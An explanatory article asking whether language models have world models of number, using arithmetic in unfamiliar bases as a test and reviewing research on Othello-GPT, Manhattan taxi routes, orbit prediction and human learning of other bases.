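# Arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases as a test of whether language models have a world model

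## What is the question, and why ask it with number bases?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do arithmetic, but researchers disagree about how. A model may work out its answers using an internal representation of numbers, a kind of world model. Or it may have learned from its training text only which strings of digits usually follow which. Sums in an unfamiliar number base, such as base 8 or base 9, are one way to tell these possibilities apart, because the usual strings are wrong there. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave such sums to GPT-4 and three other models and found them much less accurate than in base 10. But people who understand numbers are also slow and error-prone in base 9, so it is not obvious what the models' errors show.

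### Numbers, numerals and carrying

A number is a quantity, and a numeral is a written sign for it. A dozen eggs is the same number of eggs whether the label on the box is 12 or XII. The distinction rarely matters in daily life, because almost everyone writes numbers in the same system. It becomes clear when the base changes, because most of the numerals change while the numbers stay the same.

The everyday number system uses place value, in which a digit's value depends on its column. The base is the number of units in one column that make one unit of the next. In base 10 the columns, from the right, are ones, tens and hundreds, so 27 stands for two tens and seven ones. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its columns are ones, nines and eighty-ones, so 27 stands for two nines and seven ones, which is twenty-five. Counting in base 9 runs 7, 8, 10, 11, and the numeral after 18 is 20. Bases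 above ten need extra digits, which are conventionally letters, so A stands for ten in base 11. In any base B, a numeral with the digits a, b and c stands for a × B² + b × B + c.

Addition works column by column from the right. In each column, you add the two digits and any carry from the column before. If the total is smaller than the base, you write it down. Otherwise, you subtract the base, write what is left and carry 1 to the next column.

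Slides by Wu and colleagues for a talk on their paper use the example 27 + 62. In base 10, 7 + 2 is 9 and 2 + 6 is 8, so nothing carries and the answer is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 is nine, which is written 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100. Converting to decimal confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 25 and 62 means 56, and their sum is 81, or 9², which is written 100 in base 9.

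| Base | What 27 stands for, in decimal | What 62 stands for, in decimal | Sum in decimal | Sum written in the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23 | 50 | 73 | 111 |
| 9 | 25 | 56 | 81 | 100 |
| 10 | 27 | 62 | 89 | 89 |
| 11 | 29 | 68 | 97 | 89 |

In the base-11 row, no column adds up to eleven or more, so the correct answer is written 89, just as in base 10, although it now stands for ninety-seven. A system that ignored the instruction about the base would still be marked correct. Wu and colleagues therefore used only sums whose answer in the changed base differs from the answer in base 10.

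### How a language model produces an answer

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. Large models typically have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, according to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). The column procedure needs the separate digits, but when a model receives 27 as one token, the input doesn't show that the number begins with a 2. The model must have learned that about the token elsewhere.

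Training starts with a game of guessing the next word, as Kenneth Li describes it in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). The network receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the stored values that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Developers repeat this over much of the text on the internet.

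A network at this stage only continues text. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small early model, which continued the words into an invented sentence about a president who resigned under fire. Developers therefore train the network further to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of answer that get high ratings. Piper argues that "it just predicts the next word" is a poor description of a current chatbot, though it fits GPT-2 well enough. The further training matters for the base-9 test because it lets an experimenter simply tell a model which base to use.

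It also matters whether the model answers at once or writes out steps first. A model writes its answer from left to right, but carrying runs from right to left. The leading 1 of 100, for example, comes from two successive carries that start in the ones column, yet the model has to write it first. Because the network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, a model that answers at once has to work out all the carries internally before it writes anything. A chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written before the final answer, spreads the work out, because each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. In a sample solution by Wu and colleagues for 25 + 68 in base 11, 5 + 8 is 12 in base 11, so the ones digit is 2 and 1 carries; 2 + 6 is 8, and the carry makes it 9, so the result is 92.

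In 2023, experimenters usually got models to write out intermediate steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, and Wu and colleagues tested their models with and without that phrase. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning without being prompted. The closest human comparison is between doing a sum mentally under time pressure and doing it on paper.

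### Two views of what the training produces

One view is that language models only reproduce patterns of text. The linguist Emily Bender argues for it using a distinction between form and meaning. Bender's (2024) working definitions are that form is marks on a page, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning is the relationship between form and something outside language. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that because the training data is only form, a model has no access to meaning and generates text without a model of the world. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and so exposed how far models had relied on them. On this view, a model learns surface statistics, a long list of correlations between strings that do not reflect the process that produced the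 strings. It writes 89 after "27 + 62 =" because 89 followed that expression in the training text, or because similar strings did, and quantities play no part. Bender has not softened this position, and told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life).

The opposing view is that predicting text well has led models to represent what the text is about. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that next-token prediction is the task that shaped the network, not a description of what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander suggests that children learn to add partly because only a mechanism of addition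 correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", and that prediction shapes a network in much the same way. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example. A weak predictor completes a case note about a cough with the word "fever" because the two words often occur together. To keep getting more accurate, a predictor eventually needs something like a theory of the disease. On this view, a good enough model answers 27 + 62 with 89 because it represents the two quantities internally and combines them.

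Neither argument settles the question for sums. Bender argues that the training data limits what a network can learn, but whether a network can learn the structure of numbers from strings of digits is the point in dispute. Numbers may be an unusually favourable case for a learner that has only text, because written sums themselves obey the rules of addition, whereas writing about tigers only describes them. Alexander gives a reason why a mechanism for addition would help a network predict text, but training may not find one, or may find one that works only on base-10 numerals, which people use for nearly all the sums they write down.

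Correct answers in base 10 are also weak evidence of a world model. There are 90 two-digit numbers and so 8,100 ordered pairs of them, few enough for a large network to store every answer.

### Why change the base?

Changing the base distinguishes knowing the rule for addition from knowing the answers, because the column procedure does not depend on the base being ten. In their slides, Wu and colleagues write the procedure as a single function, ADD, with the base as a setting, and contrast it with separate routines for base 10, base 9 and so on. A system that has the general procedure should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. A system that has only stored base-10 answers, or a routine that works only in base 10, will tend to give the base-10 answer, 89, which is not a valid numeral in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

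Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f_w that takes an input x to an output y, where w is the set of conditions that govern the task. For addition, w includes the base. The conditions that hold in most text make up the "default world", and a task with one of them changed is a counterfactual task. Wu and colleagues also call w a "world model", but in most of the debate that term means something inside the network. The experimenter specifies w in the prompt, which for a base-9 sum states that all numbers are in base 9 and lists the digits from 0 to 8.

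A model could solve many counterfactual tasks by undoing a simple substitution. For example, if an experimenter makes a logic puzzle about dogs absurd by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", a model could swap the word back and solve the familiar puzzle, perhaps from memory. Relabelling digits does not turn base-9 addition into base-10 addition, because the carries fall in different places. A model can still convert both numerals to decimal, add them and convert the result back, as in the check on 27 + 62 above. But to do that it has to work out what the numerals stand for, which is a good part of what the test is meant to measure.

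The comparison with base 10 is still not perfectly even. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has one more digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They also don't claim that base 9 is absent from the training text. Bases 8 and 16 certainly appear there, since programmers use them, so correct answers in those bases could come partly from memory. A model that adds well may also give a wrong answer because it missed the instruction about the base. To detect this, Wu and colleagues also check comprehension with a simpler question, which is what number follows 78 in base 9 (the answer is 80).

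### The analogy with people

One objection to reading much into the models' errors is that most people find these sums hard too. Wu and colleagues raise it in their slides: "Wait, I can't do base-9 arithmetic easily either".

An accountant asked to add 27 and 62 in base 9 will probably hesitate, and may well say 89 or 90 before arriving at 100. Nobody would conclude that the accountant doesn't know what numbers are. Years of practice have made the base-10 answers automatic, and that habit interferes in base 9. Similarly, a language model's training text contained far more sums in base 10 than in base 9, so its mistakes in base 9 may come from a lack of practice and need not show that it doesn't understand numbers.

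This claim implies only that a model's errors don't prove a lack of understanding. It isn't evidence that the model does understand, since a system that had only memorised strings would also make errors. Wu and colleagues respond with the hypothesis that people may do worse in base 9 when they have to hurry, but not necessarily when they have ample time to reason and revise.

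## What would separate a world model from surface statistics?

Errors in base 9 could come from a lack of practice or from the lack of a world model, and we can't tell which from an accuracy score. We need to define a world model in a way that lets experiments provide evidence for or against one. Simpler domains than arithmetic, such as board games and street maps, also help because researchers know exactly what a correct model of them would contain.

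### Defining the two terms

Correct answers to new questions don't rule out surface statistics, the regularities in what text tends to follow other text. For example, when two decimal numerals end in 7 and 2, their sum ends in 9. A system that had learned this regularity would get the last digit right in sums it had never seen, without representing any quantity.

A world model is an internal representation whose structure matches that of some domain and which the system uses to produce its answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this idea into something testable. Suppose that w is a state of the world, α(w) is the text that describes it, and f₁ is the part of the network that turns text into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that

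g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. For 27 + 62 in base 9, w could be the two quantities together with the base, α(w) the prompt, and φ(w) the first quantity, twenty-five. "Simple" usually means linear, so that g is only a weighted sum of the values inside the network. If g could be any function at all, the definition would be empty, because g could do the calculation itself.

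Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function recovers the description directly from the input, and "emergent" if none recovers it from the output. It is "causal" if it affects what the network produces.

If a network receives the digits a and b separately, the value of a two-digit base-10 numeral is 10a + b, a weighted sum of the input, so finding that value inside the network would show very little. If the base B varies from one prompt to the next, the value is aB + b. Finding it would show more, because it requires multiplying one part of the input by another, and no single weighted sum gives it for every base. Finding the value of the answer just before the network writes it would also be unsurprising. Finding the values of the two numerals being added would be more interesting.

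On this definition, a system can give perfect answers without having a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They also speculate that the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a "local" world model, which works for only some inputs. For example, a language model could have a world model that works for base-10 numerals but not for base-9 numerals.

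### Changed forms, probes and interventions

The simplest way to get evidence is to change the form of a question, as the base-9 test does, and see whether the answers stay right. If they do, the system isn't just repeating stored answers, but several mechanisms could still have produced the right ones. A wrong answer can come from a fault at any stage of the computation.

Experimenters can instead examine the network's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from that activity. They run the network on many inputs, record the activity, and train the probe on cases where they know the right value. If the probe then succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute much of the quantity itself, so experimenters usually train the same probe on a network with random parameters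 for comparison.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter keeps the input the same, changes the internal activity, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A successful intervention shows that the representation affects the output on the inputs tested, but the network may have other ways of reaching the same output.

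### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) combined all of these methods on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which can change many times during a game.

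Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as C4 or E6, without the rules, the colours or any indication that the squares form a board. Given part of a new game, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

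They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues intervened by altering the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, for instance from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, so a record of which moves had followed which boards would be useless. In those cases, the edit reduced the average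 from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that a linear probe was enough if it used different labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also flip a disc by adding a vector to the network's activity, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier linear probes had failed because their labels didn't match how the network represented the board. A probe for numbers could fail in the same way if it were trained to find one overall value in a network that stores separate digits.

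Late in the game, Othello-GPT seems to predict legal moves using both its internal representation of the board and shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. When few squares are empty, the network may have shortcuts that need only part of the board. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions.

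Later work mostly supports the claim that language models trained on Othello games represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven such models and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier research as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

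### Street directions in Manhattan

Othello-GPT's nearly perfect record of legal moves would have been weak evidence of a world model without the probes and edits. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move over 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

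Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two stricter tests. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

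Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to three networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections. Each ride gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as north or south-west. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and the third on random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and probes recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. But on the compression test, where a perfect score is 1, they scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 respectively. The street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

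The shortest-route network was also fragile. It produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% when 1% of its turns were replaced with random legal ones. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. The contrast was similar in Othello, where a network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Random games include positions that good players avoid, so the variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. Ordinary text about arithmetic is more like the championship games, since nearly all of it is in base 10.

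In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's position as represented in the network, by subtracting the vector for its current intersection and adding the vector for another one next to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used vectors for random intersections. These results show that the network had a faithful map and used it to choose turns.

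Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad directions to the network losing track of its position. The vectors for different intersections overlap, and on long rides the signal for the correct intersection weakens far from the destination, so the signal for another can override it. When they strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Similarly, a person can know how to add in base 9 and still forget a carry.

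Part of the earlier study still stands. A compression score of 0.69 is well below 1. In a network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard, so the pessimistic reading is much better supported there.

The training method also matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found that a probe identified where a street led 94.8% of the time in networks trained this way, compared with 81.9% in networks trained the ordinary way. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the taxi data when networks learn to predict several tokens ahead.

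### Orbits and inductive bias

Another way to look for a world model is to give a trained network a new task. A learner with only a few examples has to guess how they extend to other cases, and its tendency to favor some guesses over others is its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network with a world model should make guesses that fit that model.

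A network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. It was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. A search for the formula that best fitted them gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

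Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. This is compatible with the success of the probes, because a probe tests whether information about the board is present in the network, while the further training tests whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new.

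In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit result partly to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. A network given 100 past positions came to represent the dimensions of the elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's account of planetary motion, while one given only the last two represented the gravitational force, as in Newton's. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

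In arithmetic, a model that receives 27 and 28 as separate tokens also has to learn that they are neighbours. Failing to find one particular world model in a network doesn't show that the network relies only on surface statistics. The network that didn't represent Newton's forces still had a good model of ellipses, and a language model might likewise represent digits and columns accurately without representing quantities.

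### What would a world model of number be?

The compression and distinction tests also apply to numerals. A system with a world model of number should treat 81 in base 10 and 100 in base 9 as the same number, and 27 in base 10 and 27 in base 9 as different numbers. Its representation should also preserve the relations between numbers, such as their order and their sums. Finally, the system has to use this representation to produce its answers. If an experimenter changed the internal value for 27 in base 9 from twenty-five to twenty-six, the system's answer to 27 + 62 in base 9 should change from 100 to 101.

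In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in language models and reported mixed results. The models stored a good deal of information about numbers, such as what each number is divisible by, but the representations tended to be local and not robust.

A system could answer a sum in at least four ways, and only one of them needs such a model.

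A system that relies on **recall of strings** reproduces an answer from its training text, or from similar strings. In base 10, it should do well on common sums and worse on long or rare ones. In base 9, it should usually answer 27 + 62 with 89, unless its training text included that sum in base 9.

**A decimal procedure with correction.** The system adds as if in base 10 and then adjusts the result. There is an exact rule for the adjustment. Let S be the ordinary decimal sum, and let c₀, c₁ and so on be 1 for each column that carries in base B, counting from the right, and 0 for each column that doesn't. For any base below ten, the correct answer, read as if it were a decimal numeral, is

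S + (10 − B) × (c₀ + 10c₁ + 100c₂ + …).

For 27 + 62 in base 9, both columns carry, so the answer is the base-10 sum, 89, plus corrections of 1 and 10, which gives 100. In base 8 the corrections are 2 and 20, which gives 111. A system that adds in base 10 and then corrects for carries should be accurate in base 10, even on sums it has never seen, and less accurate in base 9, especially when there are several carries. Its typical errors in base 9 would be to leave out the correction, which gives 89, or to apply only part of it, which gives 90.

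**A general column procedure.** The system adds column by column, with the base as a setting, so its accuracy should depend on the number of digits and carries, not on the base. Its errors should be of the same kind in every base, such as a forgotten carry, which in base 9 would turn 100 into 80. It should never write the digit 9 in base 9.

**A system could represent quantities independently of notation.** It would work out which quantities the numerals stand for, add them, and write the total in base 9. Its accuracy in base 10 would depend on how precisely it represents quantities, and it may do worse in base 9 because the conversions are less familiar. If the right answer is 100 in base 9, some errors should be close in size, such as 88 (one too small) or 101 (one too large). Another likely error is 81, which is the right quantity written in base 10.

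| Way of answering | Base 10 | Base 9 | Likely errors for 27 + 62 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of strings | Good on common sums | Mostly wrong | 89 |
| Decimal procedure with correction | Good, including on new sums | Worse, especially with several carries | 89, 90 |
| General column procedure | Good, with occasional slips | About the same as base 10 | 80 |
| Quantity independent of notation | Good if quantities are precise | May be worse because of conversion | 81, 88, 101 |

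Lower accuracy in base 9 is what three of the four lead us to expect, including the one that represents quantities. High accuracy in base 9 counts against recall but doesn't separate the other three, since each gives the right answer when it works without slips. The errors are more informative, though a single one rarely settles the matter. The answer 89 could be a memorised string or a decimal sum without its correction. A system that answers 81 has clearly converted the numerals, but it may have converted them into decimal numerals rather than into anything independent of notation. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to look inside the network or set other tasks, such as asking whether 38 in base 9 is larger than 36 in base 10. (It is smaller, since it stands for thirty-five.)

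The general column procedure is a hard case for the definition. A system that uses it has an accurate model of how place-value numerals work in any base, which is much more than surface statistics. But the system can add correctly without representing how large the numbers are. A language model might also mix these methods, recalling common sums and calculating the rest, as Othello-GPT seems to mix its representation of the board with shortcuts.

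## How do people calculate in a base they have not practised?

People mix recall and calculation too. An adult who adds 47 and 36 in base 10 probably recalls that 7 + 6 is 13 and then works out the rest. In base 8, 7 + 6 is still thirteen, but thirteen is written 15, so the adult needs another way to get from the digits to the answer.

### Two routes to 105

One way is to convert the numbers to decimal, do the calculation, and convert the result back. To add 47 and 36 in base 8, a person can convert 47 to 4 × 8 + 7, or 39, and 36 to 3 × 8 + 6, or 30. Their sum is 69, which is one sixty-four, no eights and five ones, so the answer in base 8 is 105.

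The alternative is to add by column. In the right column, 7 + 6 is thirteen, or one eight and five ones, so you write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 4 + 3 plus the carried 1 is eight, so you write 0 and carry 1. That gives 105 directly.

| | Through decimal | By column |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Seven: 4 × 8, 32 + 7, 3 × 8, 24 + 6, 39 + 30, 69 − 64, and finding how many eights are in 5 | Five: 7 + 6, 13 − 8, 4 + 3, 7 + 1, 8 − 8 |
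| Most results to remember at once, without paper | Two: 39 and 24 | Three: the 5 already found, the carried 1 and the 7 |
| Likely wrong answers | 69, from not converting back | 83, from carrying at ten; 85, from missing the second carry |

The column route is shorter but not obviously easier to do in your head. You have to keep three digits separate in memory, and you find the digits of the answer in the reverse of the order you say them. On paper you write down each digit as you find it, so you have little to remember besides the carry.

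Both routes rely on base-10 knowledge. Even in the column method, a beginner gets the 5 by recalling that 7 + 6 is thirteen and taking away eight. Someone who had memorised the base-8 addition table would know that 7 + 6 is 15 in base 8, and could write 5 and carry 1 without subtracting. A person can therefore follow the same column procedure using decimal facts at first and base-8 facts later.

### Recalling sums and working them out

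Young children add by counting, so they take longer when there is more to count. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, by Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, describes a 1972 study by Groen and Parkman in which six-year-olds took about 400 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number. For adults the increase was only 20 milliseconds, which Groen and Parkman thought too short for counting. They concluded that adults normally recall the answers to simple sums, but count when recall fails, about one time in twenty.

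In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed an explanation of how people move from counting to recall. Each time you attend to a problem, you store a separate memory of it and its solution, called an instance. When you see the problem again, you retrieve these instances, whether or not you mean to. At first you have few instances, so you work out the answer by a general method such as counting. As they accumulate, memory supplies the answer sooner, until you stop calculating.

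The theory also predicts how fast people should improve. If N is the number of times you have practised a problem, the average time T is

T = a + b × N^(−c),

where a is the time you would still need after unlimited practice, b is the amount of time you can save, and c is the rate of learning. Most of the improvement comes early. The standard deviation of the times should also fall as practice increases, with the same exponent c.

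Involuntary retrieval would help explain why base-10 habits interfere in base 8, since 7 + 6 brings 13 to mind whatever base the instructions specify. Logan gives a similar account of the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word BLUE is printed in red.

Even within base 10, an unfamiliar notation can make adults calculate sums they would otherwise recall. In a thesis by Metcalfe (2010), people reported counting or using some other procedure much more often for "six + seven" than for 6 + 7. After practising with some of the written words, they reported more recall on new sums made from the same words. The numbers were equally familiar throughout, so the difference must have come from how they were written.

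### Learning to add letters

Psychologists needed sums that adults understand but have never practised to observe the change from calculation to recall. One solution is alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C is true because C comes two letters after A. Participants usually start by counting. To check E + 5 = K, they go through F, G, H, I and J, and find that J doesn't match K. Logan reports that each letter counted typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to the roughly one second that the rest of the task takes.

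In Logan's experiment, each person practised with ten letters, either A to J or K to T, and the numbers 2 to 5. Each sum had a true and a false version, making 80 equations, and people judged each equation six times in each of 12 sessions. For true equations that added 2, the curve Logan fitted to the response times falls from about 2.4 seconds at the first attempt to 0.9 seconds at the 72nd.

In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) concluded that practice had made the task automatic. Thevenot and colleagues report that the study's eight participants took 486 milliseconds longer for each extra letter in the first session, but only 45 in the twelfth. In a 13th session, participants switched to the half of the alphabet they hadn't practised, and the extra time per letter rose again to about 400 milliseconds. Logan took this to show that they had learned particular answers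 rather than a faster general method.

Some of the learning was deliberate. Several participants found the + 5 problems hardest and made up mnemonics for them. Logan, trying out the task, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. Logan and Klapp found that people could become just as fluent in a single session if they memorised six answers by rote.

Thevenot and colleagues doubted that practice had replaced counting, and trained 19 students for 25 sessions. Accuracy rose from 96% to 99%, and the average time fell from 3.2 seconds to 1.5. By the end, answer time increased only slightly with each added letter, but this was in large part because students had come to answer the + 5 problems faster than the + 4 problems. Without the + 5 problems, the increase was much larger.

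| | Logan and Klapp | Thevenot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 19 |
| Sessions | 12 | 25 |
| Extra time per letter, first session | 486 ms | 472 ms |
| Extra time per letter, last session | 45 ms | 108 ms |
| The same, leaving out + 5 | about 125 ms | 217 ms |

People can recite the alphabet to themselves at roughly 115 to 125 milliseconds a letter, so 217 milliseconds is enough time to count. Six of the 19 students never became faster on + 5 than on + 4, and at the end they still took 265 milliseconds longer for each extra letter. When a second experiment included + 6, the unexpectedly fast answers were on + 6 instead, which suggests that people memorise the hardest problems first. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice mostly speeds up counting.

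These results don't settle which account is right. People went back to slow counting on new letters, which fits recall, but this would also happen if they had only become faster at running through one stretch of the alphabet. In another study of made-up arithmetic, Timothy Rickard found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem. His results also count against part of Logan's theory, because the curve it predicts fitted calculation and recall separately but not the whole course of learning.

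The evidence for recall is better for ordinary small sums. In alphabet arithmetic, practising B + 4 also makes people faster at B + 2, because counting C, D, E, F includes counting C, D. Chen reported three experiments, with 108 participants in total, that tested for the same benefit in ordinary addition. Practising 4 + 3 made people faster at 4 + 3, but not at 4 + 2 or 4 + 1.

Learning base 8 to the same standard shouldn't take very long. There are 28 sums of two digits from 1 to 7, ignoring order, and only the 16 that reach eight or more are written differently from base 10. At 60 encounters each, learning those 16 would take 960 trials, or two of Logan's sessions. This estimate is probably too low, because adults already remember 7 + 6 as 13, which is wrong in base 8, whereas people starting alphabet arithmetic have no wrong answer to A + 2 in memory.

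### Adults working in other bases

Few studies have directly measured how adults add in an unfamiliar base. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025) reviews research on number symbols and number words and finds surprisingly little on how people understand numerals outside base 10.

The closest thing to a direct test is *The Role of Number Notation* (Krajcsi and Szabó, 2012), in which students learned to add in base 4. New symbols such as Ł and Đ replaced the digits 0 to 3 to limit interference from ordinary numerals. The students first practised, with the experimenter explaining the rules after each mistake, and then judged whether 120 additions of three-digit numerals were correct. One example was 19 + 42 = 61, which in base 4 with ordinary digits would be 103 + 222 = 331.

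Krajcsi and Szabó excluded three students who got more than 20% wrong, which left nineteen. The error rate was 7.4% for students who learned this notation first and 10% for those who had first learned another one that works more like Roman numerals. Students were slower and less accurate when a sum had more carries, as people are in base 10. They became faster over the session, but no more accurate.

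So adults can add in a new base after brief instruction, but they only had to check answers, which is less demanding than producing them, and guessing would have been right half the time. The experiment also had no base-10 condition, so we can't tell how much harder the new base made the task.

Adults also seem good at comparing numerals in a new base, but this doesn't show that they understand the base. Göbel and colleagues describe an experiment by Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis in which 204 adults learned one of two base-3 systems with invented symbols. They saw the first 12 numerals in order 60 times, then had to pick the larger of two numerals. They were right 81% of the time for numerals they had seen and 76% of the time for the next 12, which they hadn't seen. Krajcsi and Szabó point out that someone who reads place-value numerals as if they were in base 10 will still choose the larger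 one correctly.

Familiar digits seem to cause more trouble. Herman, Zilles and Loui interviewed 26 computer science undergraduates and gave a written test to 700 more. According to Göbel and colleagues, about 15% consistently answered as if each column were worth the same in every base. They would read the 2 in the base-16 numeral 2A as two tens instead of two sixteens. About 25% answered as if numerals in larger bases always stood for larger numbers. One student explained that "obviously binary is small, so it's smallest".

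Göbel and colleagues suggest two reasons why these students did worse than the adults who learned invented symbols. The students' tasks were harder because they had to convert, add and subtract. They also had to make an effort to suppress what they knew about ordinary digits. Something similar happens with fractions, where many children think that 1/56 is larger than 1/6 because 56 is larger than 6. Even research mathematicians show traces of this bias in their reaction times.

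Interviews with trainee teachers show that they rely on decimal habits when adding in other bases. Toker and Yazar Koldaş (2023), in *Preservice Teachers’ Reflections on Learning Number Bases and Teaching Base Ten*, gave 12 trainees problems in several bases. The trainees often forgot carries, and they expected a column to reach ten before they carried. One trainee used a correct method that still relied on decimal addition, adding 7 and 2 in base 10 and then converting the nine to base 8, which left 1 in the column and 1 to carry. The trainees found the bases easier to understand through a story about pencils, with six to a packet and six packets to a box.

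People can learn to work without decimal, at least in a classroom. Roy (2014), in *Developing Prospective Teachers’ Understanding of Addition and Subtraction with Whole Numbers*, studied 33 trainee teachers who worked only in base 8 for ten classes of nearly two hours each. In earlier, similar courses, trainees had relied on base-10 tricks and manipulated symbols without thinking about quantities. Roy's trainees therefore had to solve every problem without converting to base 10, and they learned new number names, such as "one-hundree" for 100 in base 8.

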